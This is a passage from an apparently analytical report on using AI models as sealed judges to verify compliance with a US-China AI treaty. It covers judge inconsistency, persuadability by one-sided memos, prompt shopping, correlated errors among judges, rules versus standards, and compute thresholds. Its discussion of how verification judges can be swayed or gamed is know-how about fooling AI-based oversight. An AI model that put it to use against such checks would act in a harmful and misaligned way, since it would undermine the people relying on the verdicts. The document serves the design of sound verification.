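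One likely reason a model gives different answers to the same case is that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and a busy cloud service may change that order from one request to the next. A tiny difference can change one word, which can change the rest of the argument. A legal expert who compared opposite answers to one case found that none of the reasoning was unsound. The model had weighed the considerations differently.

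The same judge is much more consistent on easier material. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 judge models five times at temperature 0 and found at least 95.5% agreement between runs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 16 judges on choosing the better of two answers and found average agreement of 0.94 on an easier benchmark and 0.91 on a harder one. Seven of the judges were at least 1.5 times as likely to change their choice when the answers swapped places on the harder benchmark as on the easier one, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less likely to.

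Stronger models are therefore more consistent when questions are repeated or reworded, and the leading models of late 2026 are probably more consistent still. But there is little sign that stronger models agree with each other when their makers trained them differently, since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were both leading models when they gave opposite advice. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found that models' legal decisions varied far less than those of people, including professional judges.

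### How far good arguments move a judge

A judge should listen to arguments, but the better writer shouldn't win every time. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how easily arguments sway AI judges, using 15 split appeal decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. Each of 20 judge set-ups (some used the same model with different amounts of reasoning) then received the facts of a case and one argument for each side, from different advocates.

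Since each advocate appeared at random on either side, it should have won half the time if the quality of its arguments made no difference. For two advocates who won *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* contests, the measure of persuadability is

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

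Swapping the order of the two sides reversed the verdict in 11% to 58% of contests. The 58% came from a small model with almost no reasoning, which apparently couldn't tell the arguments apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11% may be mostly random variation between runs, since it departed from its usual answer in 8% to 11% of runs when it saw no arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its usual answer in only 3% of those no-argument runs at its higher reasoning setting, but changed its verdict in 18% of contests when the order changed.

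Part of the effect came from legal substance. In all eight match-ups, an advocate that had seen the arguments from the real case beat a copy of itself that hadn't, though usually by a small margin. The rest presumably came from presentation.

An inspection would resemble another of their tests, in which the judge heard only one side, because the inspected state writes most of the evidence file, including any memo explaining why a large job wasn't training. The inspecting state can't answer a memo it hasn't seen. Several small models reversed their decision in more than 70% of these trials, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 19% or fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning setting, changed its decision in 11% of trials when it received the opposing argument in a fresh conversation, but in 55% when the conversation also contained its own earlier answer.

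These results suggest several precautions for a treaty:

- The judge should decide from logs and code wherever possible, and the annex should limit explanatory memos.
- The inspecting state should be able to deposit general arguments in advance, for example about how a state might disguise training.
- The judge should consider the arguments in both orders and answer "inconclusive" if the verdicts differ.
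- If the inspected state contests a draft verdict, a fresh copy of the judge should hear the objection.

### What a treaty can hold fixed

Rizner suggests that parties who expect to rely on AI should name a "model of record" in advance. Two states could also agree on the exact prompt and the random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices.

| Source of variation | What removes it | What stays uncertain |
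|---|---|---|
| The same judge gives two answers | A fixed model, prompt and seed, on identical chips and software | Whether another seed would have given the opposite verdict |
| The same rule in other words | A fixed prompt | Whether an equally good wording would have changed the verdict; how the evidence itself is worded |
| Different judges | A fixed model | Whether its reading is the one the parties meant; what happens when they replace it |

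Blair-Stanek and Van Durme fixed the seed for GPT-4o and still got varying answers, which is why the table also includes chips and software. It is easier to get the same answer each time in a sealed environment than on a public cloud service, because the parties can specify the machine and run one inspection at a time. The evidence file differs in every inspection, so the treaty can't fix its wording in advance, but it can prescribe a format and an order for the documents.

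Fixing the model, prompt and seed also makes the choice of each more important. A state could privately try thousands of prompts and then propose the one that favoured it, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing on several prompts and requiring the same verdict from all of them.

A single fixed seed has a similar weakness. If a judge favours one reading of a clause in 70% of its runs, a randomly chosen seed has a 30% chance of producing the other reading, and rerunning the judge with that seed would only repeat it. If the judge instead ran once with each of 21 agreed seeds and reported the majority verdict, it would give its usual reading about 97% of the time. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, criticise chat programs for showing a single answer and hiding how much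 the answers vary. A one-word verdict also hides this variation, so the annex could require a verdict of "inconclusive" unless at least 18 of the 21 runs agree.

### Repeating the same mistake

Majority voting makes a judge give its usual reading more consistently, whether or not that reading is right. If the judge misreads a clause in 70% of its runs, a majority vote of 21 runs will give the wrong reading 97% of the time.

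Three of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the question in its simplest form. Those models were perfectly consistent but probably hadn't engaged with the disputes at all. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in tests on contracts. One system answered 24 of 30 questions consistently, but three of those answers were wrong every time. Another answered 25 consistently, but four were wrong every time. Each system was therefore consistently right on only 21 questions.

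Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that a judge should aim above all for consistency that people can amend, and report that their own product, Arbitrus, gave the same answer however they phrased the question. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument has some force for treaties. Both governments can plan around a predictable reading, even an odd one, and can change the text if they dislike it. But rival governments may never agree on the change, because the odd reading will usually favour one of them.

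The correct reading of a treaty is the one the parties agreed to, or would have agreed to if they had thought of the case. There is no independent list of correct readings to check against. In a recent American lawsuit over a garden trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that asking this way assumes there is one correct answer, and most critics have questioned only whether the model can find it.

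### One treaty in two languages

A treaty between the United States and China would probably have equally authentic English and Chinese texts, so a judge could not ignore either one when they differed.

The United States and China have had this problem before. In the English text of their 1979 communiqué on diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses *chengren*, which can also mean "recognise", a considerably stronger commitment. American officials said they regarded the English text as binding. Differences in grammar can also cause problems. Chinese usually doesn't mark plurals and has no equivalent of "the", so a limit on "the training run" and a limit on "training runs" could look identical in Chinese. Only the English would show whether the limit applied to one run or to several together.

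Translating a rule also rewords it, so a judge might give one verdict from the English text and another from the Chinese. Purushothama and colleagues worked only in English, so their results don't show how large this effect would be. The parties could measure it by giving the judge the same evidence with each text. If the verdicts differed in an inspection, the judge should answer "inconclusive", since picking one language would favour one party. Negotiators can avoid part of the problem by putting the counting rules into a short program that both texts include unchanged.

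### Drafting to reduce disagreement

Better definitions have the strongest experimental support. He and colleagues gave one model twelve strategies for reading rules, such as "read narrowly" and "read broadly", and treated the results as twelve interpreters. They scored disagreement by entropy:

*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*)

Here *P*(*y*) is the share of interpreters who give verdict *y*. The score is 0 if all twelve agree, about 0.41 if one dissents and 1 if they split six to six. Another model then proposed rewordings, and the team kept those that reduced disagreement on difficult examples. On 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting, the scores for five rules fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

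But rewording can change what a rule requires. One rule originally told the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the reworded version told it not to "promote or condone" them. A model that doesn't mention torture clearly obeys the new rule but perhaps not the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the versions thought the change was not substantial. Two governments might consider a similar change substantial, because changing a treaty from "prevent dangerous training" to "do not conduct dangerous training" removes a state's obligation to police its companies. Only one model did the judging, so the twelve interpreters may have been more alike than real judges would be.

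Reading instructions are an easier remedy because they don't change the rule itself. Telling five models to follow one of the twelve strategies usually reduced disagreement on the rules that He and colleagues tested, but only a few strategies reduced it for "solely for humanity's benefit". Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings, so a state that expects a narrow reading of a ban should have the annex specify it.

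Tie-breaking rules settle conflicts between clauses, just as American federal law overrides state law. For the security flaw above, the treaty could let the 14-day repair go ahead and have inspectors review it afterwards. There is less direct evidence for this remedy. Zhang and colleagues found that when all of OpenAI's models broke the Model Spec on the same request, clashes between principles were a common reason, but they didn't test whether ranking the principles would help.

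Worked examples can show how a general rule applies, as past cases do in law, but the evidence that they steer AI models is mixed. The Model Spec includes an example in which a model should help a tobacco company with a business plan without moralising. Yet OpenAI's models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, a request Zhang and colleagues consider closely similar. Those models were answering users, not judging compliance, so a judge with the examples in front of it might do better. But Katz and Zamir found that showing models precedents had little effect on their decisions. An annex should therefore include examples on both sides of each boundary, with a reason for each answer, and the parties should check that the judge follows them.

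Treaty negotiators can check how much a verdict depends on the wording and the judge by holding trials on invented cases before they sign. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tests AI interpretation in a field where lawyers agree that the goal is to find the term the parties would have written, so a correct answer exists. Treaty negotiators are in a better position because they are the parties. Each delegation could write its own answers to 500 invented evidence files before seeing the other's. Where the answers differ, the delegations disagree about what the clause means and can redraft it. Where the answers match, they can be used to compare candidate judges. If a judge gets three of 500 wrong, its true error rate on similar cases could still be almost 2%.

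AI models can help find hard cases. Zhang and colleagues found that when OpenAI's models gave very different answers to a request, all five broke the Model Spec 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% when their answers were similar. Negotiators could have models generate thousands of cases, then study only those on which several judges disagree.

Each state also learns from the trials what the judge allows, so it could design a project to stay just within those limits. Each government could keep some of its cases secret until the final test, but both would learn a good deal from the rest. Nobody can write cases about techniques that don't exist yet. The parties would have to repeat the trials regularly, perhaps every year, and whenever they replaced the judge.

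## Should a treaty fix numbers or leave room for judgment?

Trials on invented cases can show negotiators which clauses their judges disagree on, but they still have to repair those clauses. They can replace a disputed word with a number, or keep the word and trust whoever applies it. Lawyers call a clause a "rule" if the parties fix its content in advance, as in "no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP". A "standard", such as "no unreasonably dangerous training run", leaves its content to whoever decides the case.

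### What each kind of clause costs

The legal economist Louis Kaplow set out the trade-off in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because its drafters have to investigate and decide what to require before any case arises, but it takes less work to apply and to advise people on. If the same situation recurs often, a rule saves work overall, because one investigation by the drafters serves every later case. If situations are rare and all different, much of the work on a rule goes into cases that never arise.

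Let *W* be the cost of writing a clause and *A* the cost of applying it once. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases exceeds

(*W*rule − *W*standard) / (*A*standard − *A*rule)

Suppose a compute annex takes 300 expert-days to write and a one-line standard takes 20, but an inspection takes 2 days under the annex and 30 under the standard. The annex takes 280 more days to write and saves 28 days per inspection, so it makes up the difference after 10 inspections. Kaplow also counted the effort of everyone who has to follow the law, so a company that consults the clause while planning a run counts as another case.

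By this reasoning, numbers suit the millions of similar jobs run in data centres, while standards suit unusual research projects. Whether a clause is a rule depends little on how simple it is. The annex on counting compute is complicated, but it is still a rule because the parties settle its content beforehand.

### Would a cheap judge make standards better?

Casey and Niblett argued in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that prediction software would remove the need to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a broad aim, and a machine would turn it into a specific instruction for each situation, such as a speed limit for one driver on one wet afternoon. People would get the flexibility of a standard and know in advance what it required. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* similarly forecasts that computing will bring "computable standards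 and dynamic rules".

A state could submit its plan for a training run to a sealed judge and learn before starting whether the run was "unreasonably dangerous". If the judge cut the time needed to apply that standard from 30 days to 3, the annex would need 280 inspections instead of 10 to save as much time as it took to create.

However, AI can also reduce the expert time needed to write rules. If it cut the drafting of the annex from 300 days to 50, the break-even point would fall back to 30 inspections. And expert time is a small part of what a treaty costs. Two rival governments would pay for a thousand expert-days to avoid one serious dispute over whether a run was unreasonable.

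The machine also needs an aim. *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (Surden 2024) traces the hope that machines could apply law without human judgment back at least to Jeremy Bentham. As the title suggests, automation may only move the judgment elsewhere. If a treaty required a judge to balance the benefits of AI against its risks, somebody would still have to decide how much risk a cure for a disease was worth, and the United States and China may not agree.

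Sheppard (2021) warns in *The Reasonableness Machine* that people who want to automate a legal standard will be tempted by whichever reading is easiest to compute. Sheppard's example is the American negligence test, which asks what a reasonably prudent person would have done. A programmer might replace that with what the average person does, because averages are easy to calculate. Under a treaty that required "reasonable safeguards", the same shortcut would approve whatever most AI companies were doing, even if they had all cut their safeguards.

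Another reading of the negligence test, the Learned Hand formula, compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. It would work badly here because experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Sheppard expects better technology to make the mainstream readings affordable eventually, but thinks replacing jurors with a machine would still deprive citizens of a chance to deliberate about the law.

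### How AI judges handle rules and standards

Several experiments show what AI models do with the freedom a standard gives them. The earliest began as tests of human judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had 31 American federal judges decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They varied a weak precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect. The rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent, yet the judges never mentioned the defendants' characteristics in their written reasons.

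In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy didn't. Law students had behaved the same way. Prompts designed to make the model decide more like a human judge failed.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, compared a rule with a standard. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied in a case about a car accident. Some judges had a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs, while others had a standard that points to the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experiment produced at best weak evidence that the rule constrained judges more. According to a summary posted by Lutzi (2023), judges under the standard tended to choose the law of the accident's location anyway.

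Posner and Saran repeated this experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner calls the AI in the war crimes experiment "a formalist", meaning it applied the law strictly and disregarded sympathy. He doubts that this is a strength and asks whether anyone would want law students as judges.

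GPT-5's perfect score is easier to interpret for the rule than for the standard. Posner and Saran counted every departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge who departs from the surface reading of a standard may be using the discretion it grants. GPT-5 may have applied the standard consistently because it treated it as a rule.

Katz and Zamir compared about 50,000 decisions by people and models. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice disregarded the law, whereas people balanced the two. That would be a problem for a clause such as "the limit applies unless the circumstances make it unreasonable", which requires that balance. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2024 or 2025.

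Newer models did well on *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 256 real criminal cases in 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote out the court's actual judgment and two flawed ones. One flawed judgment applied the statute mechanically and ignored the circumstances, and the other argued from grounds that the law or the record didn't support. Tu and colleagues then recorded which of the three each model's outcome most resembled, using 128 cases for the final test.

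| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the mechanical judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open) | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 44 | 26 | 58 |

When the four commercial models were wrong, they fell back on the statute's default outcome in 39 of 53 cases, though Gemini's split of 7 to 5 could easily be chance. The three open models, whose weights anyone can download, relied on unsupported grounds in 125 of 185 wrong answers. They were also the weakest models tested, so ability probably explains the difference better than openness does.

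Even so, the result matters for a treaty, because two rival states may insist on a judge whose weights both can examine. Tu and colleagues partly remedied the problem by assigning a separate AI agent to establish each element of the offence and letting the judge rely only on facts those agents had established. They also gave the judge lessons from how courts had treated comparable circumstances. With this system, Qwen's misses fell from 58 to 19, and 12 of those 19 were mechanical. A treaty annex could similarly break a standard into elements, with a separate finding on each.

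### What court cases can and cannot show

Models have read many judgments about theft and negligence, so they have a good idea of how courts usually decide those cases. A new treaty's terms would have no such history, since no court has ever ruled on "unreasonably dangerous training". Without a settled reading to apply, a formalist judge might rely on the nearest number in the text or on its maker's views about AI safety.

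The scoring doesn't carry over to treaties either. Tu and colleagues could compare each verdict with what a court had decided. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average sentence of a group of human judges as its benchmark and found that every model was closer to that average than the judges were. A treaty has no past verdict and no pool of neutral judges to average. The experiments are better evidence about a judge's habits, such as ignoring sympathy. Two rival states would probably welcome that habit, since each would worry about a judge that favoured the other.

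Human judges are also a modest benchmark, because they can be inconsistent when they have discretion. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who had considerable discretion. For 17 of them, a small formula using facts such as age and past warrants could reproduce at least 85% of their decisions, excluding cases that no simple formula explained. But the formulas differed between magistrates, and two magistrates ruled the same way on similar cases only about 55% of the time.

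With a single AI judge, a standard would probably become one private rule that neither government had written. The parties could learn part of it through trials, but they could read all of an ordinary rule. The best case for a standard comes from the decisions that the formulas couldn't explain. Manchanda and colleagues checked a sample of these by hand and traced all of them to errors in the data, charges in other counties, or case details missing from the court's database. A judge that read the whole evidence file would see such details, but couldn't consider them under a numerical limit.

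If a sealed judge gives only a one-word verdict, a ruling based on a standard is harder to accept than one based on a numeric limit. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that people should judge an AI judge by its output and accept it if its opinions persuade experts as well as an average human judge's do, but that decisions alone would probably not be enough. A state found to have exceeded a compute limit can repeat the calculation from its own records, but a state told that its training run was "unreasonable" cannot know which circumstances counted against it.

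### How a number goes out of date

Compute becomes a less reliable measure of danger every year as training methods improve, so the objections to standards don't settle whether a treaty should fix numbers. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a run at a fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would after two years produce a model that would have needed 9×10²⁵ FLOP when the limit was set. After three years, it would produce one that would have needed 2.7×10²⁶. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the parties would have to cut the limit to 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP after two years, close to the limit MIRI proposes for today.

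Developers also improve a model after its main training run. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5, the newer and generally stronger model, had taken less compute to train. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training. A limit based only on total compute would have ranked the weaker model above the stronger one.

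A training total doesn't include the compute a model uses while answering. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2×10¹¹ operations to process a token. If a user has it make 100 attempts at a hard problem, each 10 million tokens long, and keeps the best, the total is 2×10²⁰ operations. That is 1/50,000 of the compute in a training run at the limit, but the extra attempts can turn a model that usually fails into one that nearly always succeeds. A state could therefore comply with the limit and still make its models much more useful by using more compute to run them.

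A fixed number can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train harmless specialised models with 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors have to check them all.

People also plan around numerical limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped cruisers at 10,000 tons. Most earlier cruisers had been smaller, but the major navies soon built many at or near the cap, and some secretly exceeded it. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, an AI developer that had planned a run of 1.2×10²⁵ might similarly cut it to 9.9×10²⁴ and use the saved chip time for whatever the counting rule leaves out, such as a stronger teacher model. The inspecting state would then learn little from totals just under the limit about which projects were the most ambitious, and estimation error would make it difficult to reach a firm verdict on them.

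Compute still has advantages over other proxies. A state can calculate it before training starts, and at any given time larger runs tend to produce more capable models. Compute is therefore a good way to decide which projects deserve a closer look, though the case for making it the only test is weaker.

### One limit in three mixed designs

Negotiators can combine a number with judgment in at least three ways. Suppose a treaty takes effect in January 2028 with a figure of 10²⁵ FLOP.

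- **Trigger.** A run above 10²⁵ can't go ahead until a review finds that the model would not be unreasonably dangerous.
- **Safe zones.** The treaty bans unreasonably dangerous runs. Runs below 10²⁴ always comply, runs above 10²⁵ are always in breach, and a judge decides the rest.
- **Revisable number.** Runs above 10²⁵ are in breach, but a joint body updates the figure each January. If it follows a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the limit is 3.3×10²⁴ in 2029 and 1.1×10²⁴ in 2030.

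The table applies these designs and a fixed ban to four projects. The 2030 model uses methods nine times as efficient as those of 2028, so its 6×10²⁴ FLOP is equivalent to 5.4×10²⁵ FLOP with 2028 methods.

| Project | Fixed ban | Trigger | Safe zones | Revisable number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model, 2×10²⁵, 2028 | Breach | Reviewed, probably allowed | Breach | Breach |
| General model, 9.5×10²⁴, 2028 | Allowed | Allowed | Judged | Allowed |
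| General model, 6×10²⁴, 2030 | Allowed | Allowed | Judged | Breach |
| Small model trained on virus data, 10²³, 2028 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The trigger spares the harmless weather model but doesn't change the result for the other three. A lower figure would work better. Because crossing it leads only to a review, the parties could set it at 10²⁴, which would also bring both general models under review. The EU's threshold, which a company can contest, already works somewhat like this. But a government could drag out the reviews of a rival's projects, so the treaty would need a deadline and a default outcome if the reviewers missed it.

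Safe zones give most developers certainty and reduce the benefit of stopping just below 10²⁵. But their effect depends on how the judge treats runs between the two figures. A formalist judge might reason that a run below the upper limit can't be a breach, which would turn the standard back into a fixed ban. The annex should list what the judge has to establish for these runs, such as test scores, the share of listed subjects in the training data and the depth of the design, and specify what happens when the findings conflict. "Unreasonably dangerous" would then mean something close to "fails two of these three tests". This is still a rule, but it is harder to plan around than a single total.

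None of the designs catches the virus model, because its compute is tiny. The parties could limit the lower safe zone to models whose training data comply with a ban on certain subjects, and send all other models to the judge.

The revisable number deals best with progress in training methods, but the parties have to agree on each revision. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, calls the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. California required disclosures first so that later policies could rest on better evidence. Treaty parties could do the same by having the joint body collect evidence about training methods from the start.

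Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, a large majority of the parties can tighten the schedules for chemicals already on the list, and the change binds everyone. That can't work in a treaty between two states, because either can block a change. The government that is ahead in efficient methods gains the most from an outdated limit and will want to keep it. The treaty should therefore lower the limit automatically each year unless both states agree to hold it. A state that wanted to delay would then have to persuade its rival, whereas under an ordinary revision clause it could refuse to vote.

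An automatic schedule may lower the limit too fast. If methods improved only twofold a year, the limit in 2030 should be 2.5×10²⁴, more than twice the scheduled figure, and the treaty would ban runs that the parties had meant to allow. A ban on research into better training methods would make this more likely. A sealed judge could use each state's files to work out how much compute that state's newest method needs to reach a fixed test score. It would report only whether efficiency had improved by more or less than the parties had assumed in the schedule. Even that answer would reveal something about each state's secret methods to its rival, so the judge should give a single answer covering both states.

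The treaty also has to cover runs in progress when the limit changes. Applying the new figure to them would put a state in breach for a project that was lawful when it began. Applying the old figure would encourage states to start many runs each December. The parties could apply the figure in force on the day a run began, provided the state had deposited its plan by then and the run had used a stated share of its planned compute by the end of January.

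## How sure must a verdict be, and how much may it reveal?

The judge will sometimes apply a limit wrongly, even if the parties word it carefully and keep it up to date. The inspecting state will also learn something about its rival from every answer the judge releases. The parties therefore have to decide how many errors they can accept and how many answers the judge may release.

### When half the alarms are false

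Suppose a treaty produces 1,000 verdicts a year, and 10 of them concern real breaches. The judge catches 95% of breaches and wrongly reports a breach in 1% of compliant cases. In an average year, it catches 9.5 of the 10 breaches and wrongly reports a breach in 9.9 of the 990 compliant cases. About half of its reported breaches are therefore false, although 99% of its verdicts are right. If one case in 1,000 were a breach, 91% of its reported breaches would be false.

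A "compliant" verdict is much more reliable than an alarm, since only about one in 2,000 is wrong. An alarm justifies further investigation but is weak grounds for a penalty.

The parties could add a second judge and report a breach only if both judges find one. This helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Their error correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

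| Arrangement | Breaches caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| Two judges, unrelated errors | 9.0 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Two judges, error correlation 0.56 | 9.3 | 5.6 | 38% |

The correlation in the last row comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which asked three leading models from different companies to pick the better of two answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of these shared mistakes may be correct answers that a faulty answer key marked wrong. Treaty judges that err less often might also share a different proportion of their errors.

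A common formula converts a panel of *n* judges with average error correlation *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent votes:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Hossain and colleagues' three judges are worth 1.41 independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2 when deciding whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 people 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have done so 99.99% of the time. If any added judges were as correlated as these nine, the panel could never be worth more than 2.6 votes, however many were added.

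It is less clear whether choosing judges from different companies helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with correlations of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The errors of leading models correlated far less with those of small open models (0.07), but the small models were wrong more often. A mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models. Using an American judge and a Chinese judge might reassure both governments without making the verdicts much more accurate. An ordinary program that recalculates the totals is more likely than a second AI judge to make different mistakes.

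### Sampling with a judge that makes mistakes

If a duty covers every job on the chips and 300 random checks find no violation, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of jobs break the rule. But a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless jobs will flag about three in a sample of 300, so a fully compliant state would get a clean result only 5% of the time. For that state to get a clean result 95% of the time, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless job in 5,800.

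The alternative is to tolerate a few flags. The table assumes the same judge as before and a sample of 300 jobs.

| Flags needed for a "breach" verdict | Chance of accusing a fully compliant state | Chance of catching a state with 3% forbidden jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 18% | 99% |
| 8 | 1% | 89% |
| 12 | Under 0.01% | 48% |

Eight looks like a sensible cut-off, but it would catch a state with 1% forbidden jobs only 23% of the time, compared with 95% for a judge that never erred. The table also assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge regularly misreads one common type of medical research, a state that does a lot of that research will receive far more than three false flags. Trials on files that both sides can read should therefore include each state's ordinary work.

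### How many misses a treaty can survive

A judge can miss most breaches and still deter them. Suppose an undetected breach is worth *G* to the inspected state, an accusation costs it *P*, the judge catches a breach with probability *x*, and it accuses a compliant state with probability *f*. On average, breaching the treaty brings the state *G* − *xP* and complying brings it −*fP*. Complying is better if

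*P*(*x* − *f*) > *G*

If an accusation harms a state ten times as much as a breach would benefit it, and the false alarm rate is 1%, the judge needs to catch only 11% of breaches to deter them. False alarms weaken deterrence because a state that expects to be accused even if it complies has less reason to comply.

This is a simplified version of the model in Weissenberger's *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (1991), which analyses limits on the size of nuclear tests. If a rival can be deterred, the best cut-off is the one that leads to the fewest false accusations while still making cheating unattractive. Weissenberger adds that some safety margin is sensible, because a cut-off even slightly too lenient would not deter cheating. If the rival would probably either comply without inspections or cheat despite them, the inspecting state should weigh the harm from each kind of error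 by its likelihood.

Deterrence also depends on whether anyone believes the alarm. If half of all alarms are false, a guilty state can plausibly blame a software error. If only half of alarms lead to a penalty, the judge in the example above has to catch 21% of breaches, instead of 11%, to deter a breach. If only one in ten does, even a judge that catches every breach won't deter.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither side could predict the size of its own explosions exactly. According to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, they agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, though either side could demand consultations about them. An AI treaty could include a similar allowance, which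 would make a third or fourth breach harder to excuse as an accident. But a state might plan to use up its allowance every year.

### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks of the early 1960s show how governments choose such numbers. Seismometers couldn't always tell a Soviet underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained tremors. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the United States long asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to sample 20% of the unidentified events. It later treated 8 to 10 as enough to deter cheating. By February 1963 it was asking for seven, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering two or three.

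That month William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, expected 40 to 50 unexplained events a year and thought that intelligence might explain half of them. CIA director John McCone recorded this in a *Memorandum for the File*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published. Foster's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the extra inspections would have helped. The table gives the chance that inspectors who chose events at random would visit the site of at least one illegal test.

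| Illegal tests and unexplained events in a year | 3 inspections | 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 test among 50 events | 6% | 14% |
| 1 test among 25 events | 12% | 28% |
| 5 tests among 50 events | 28% | 55% |
| 5 tests among 25 events | 50% | 84% |

Seven inspections are better in every row, but the arithmetic doesn't show how high a chance is enough. Foster's staff thought the Soviets might get away with one test or a few, but not with a useful series. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought six inspections, or eight to ten, would probably rule out a significant test, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19*. McCone argued in the same file that careful planners could carry out a useful series undetected. McNamara also thought a world without a test ban was riskier than one with an imperfect ban.

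*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the figures of three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The two sides even disagreed about what the Americans had offered. Khrushchev thought an American negotiator had already agreed to two to four inspections, while the negotiator insisted the number was eight to ten. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the negotiator had been talking informally to the Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections altogether, and the treaty signed in August left underground tests legal.

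A yearly quota had another weakness, because a state that saw the year's last inspection in June could test more safely until December. In April 1963 the United States and Britain reportedly proposed about 30 inspections spread over seven years (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). That would have averaged just over four a year and made it harder to predict when the inspections would run out.

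Parties to an AI treaty would have to decide how small a breach the judge must catch, how reliably and how quickly. Daley warns that opponents can present any remaining loophole as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable. The parties could make that argument harder to make by writing down acceptable error rates before they test any judge.

### What a one-word answer gives away

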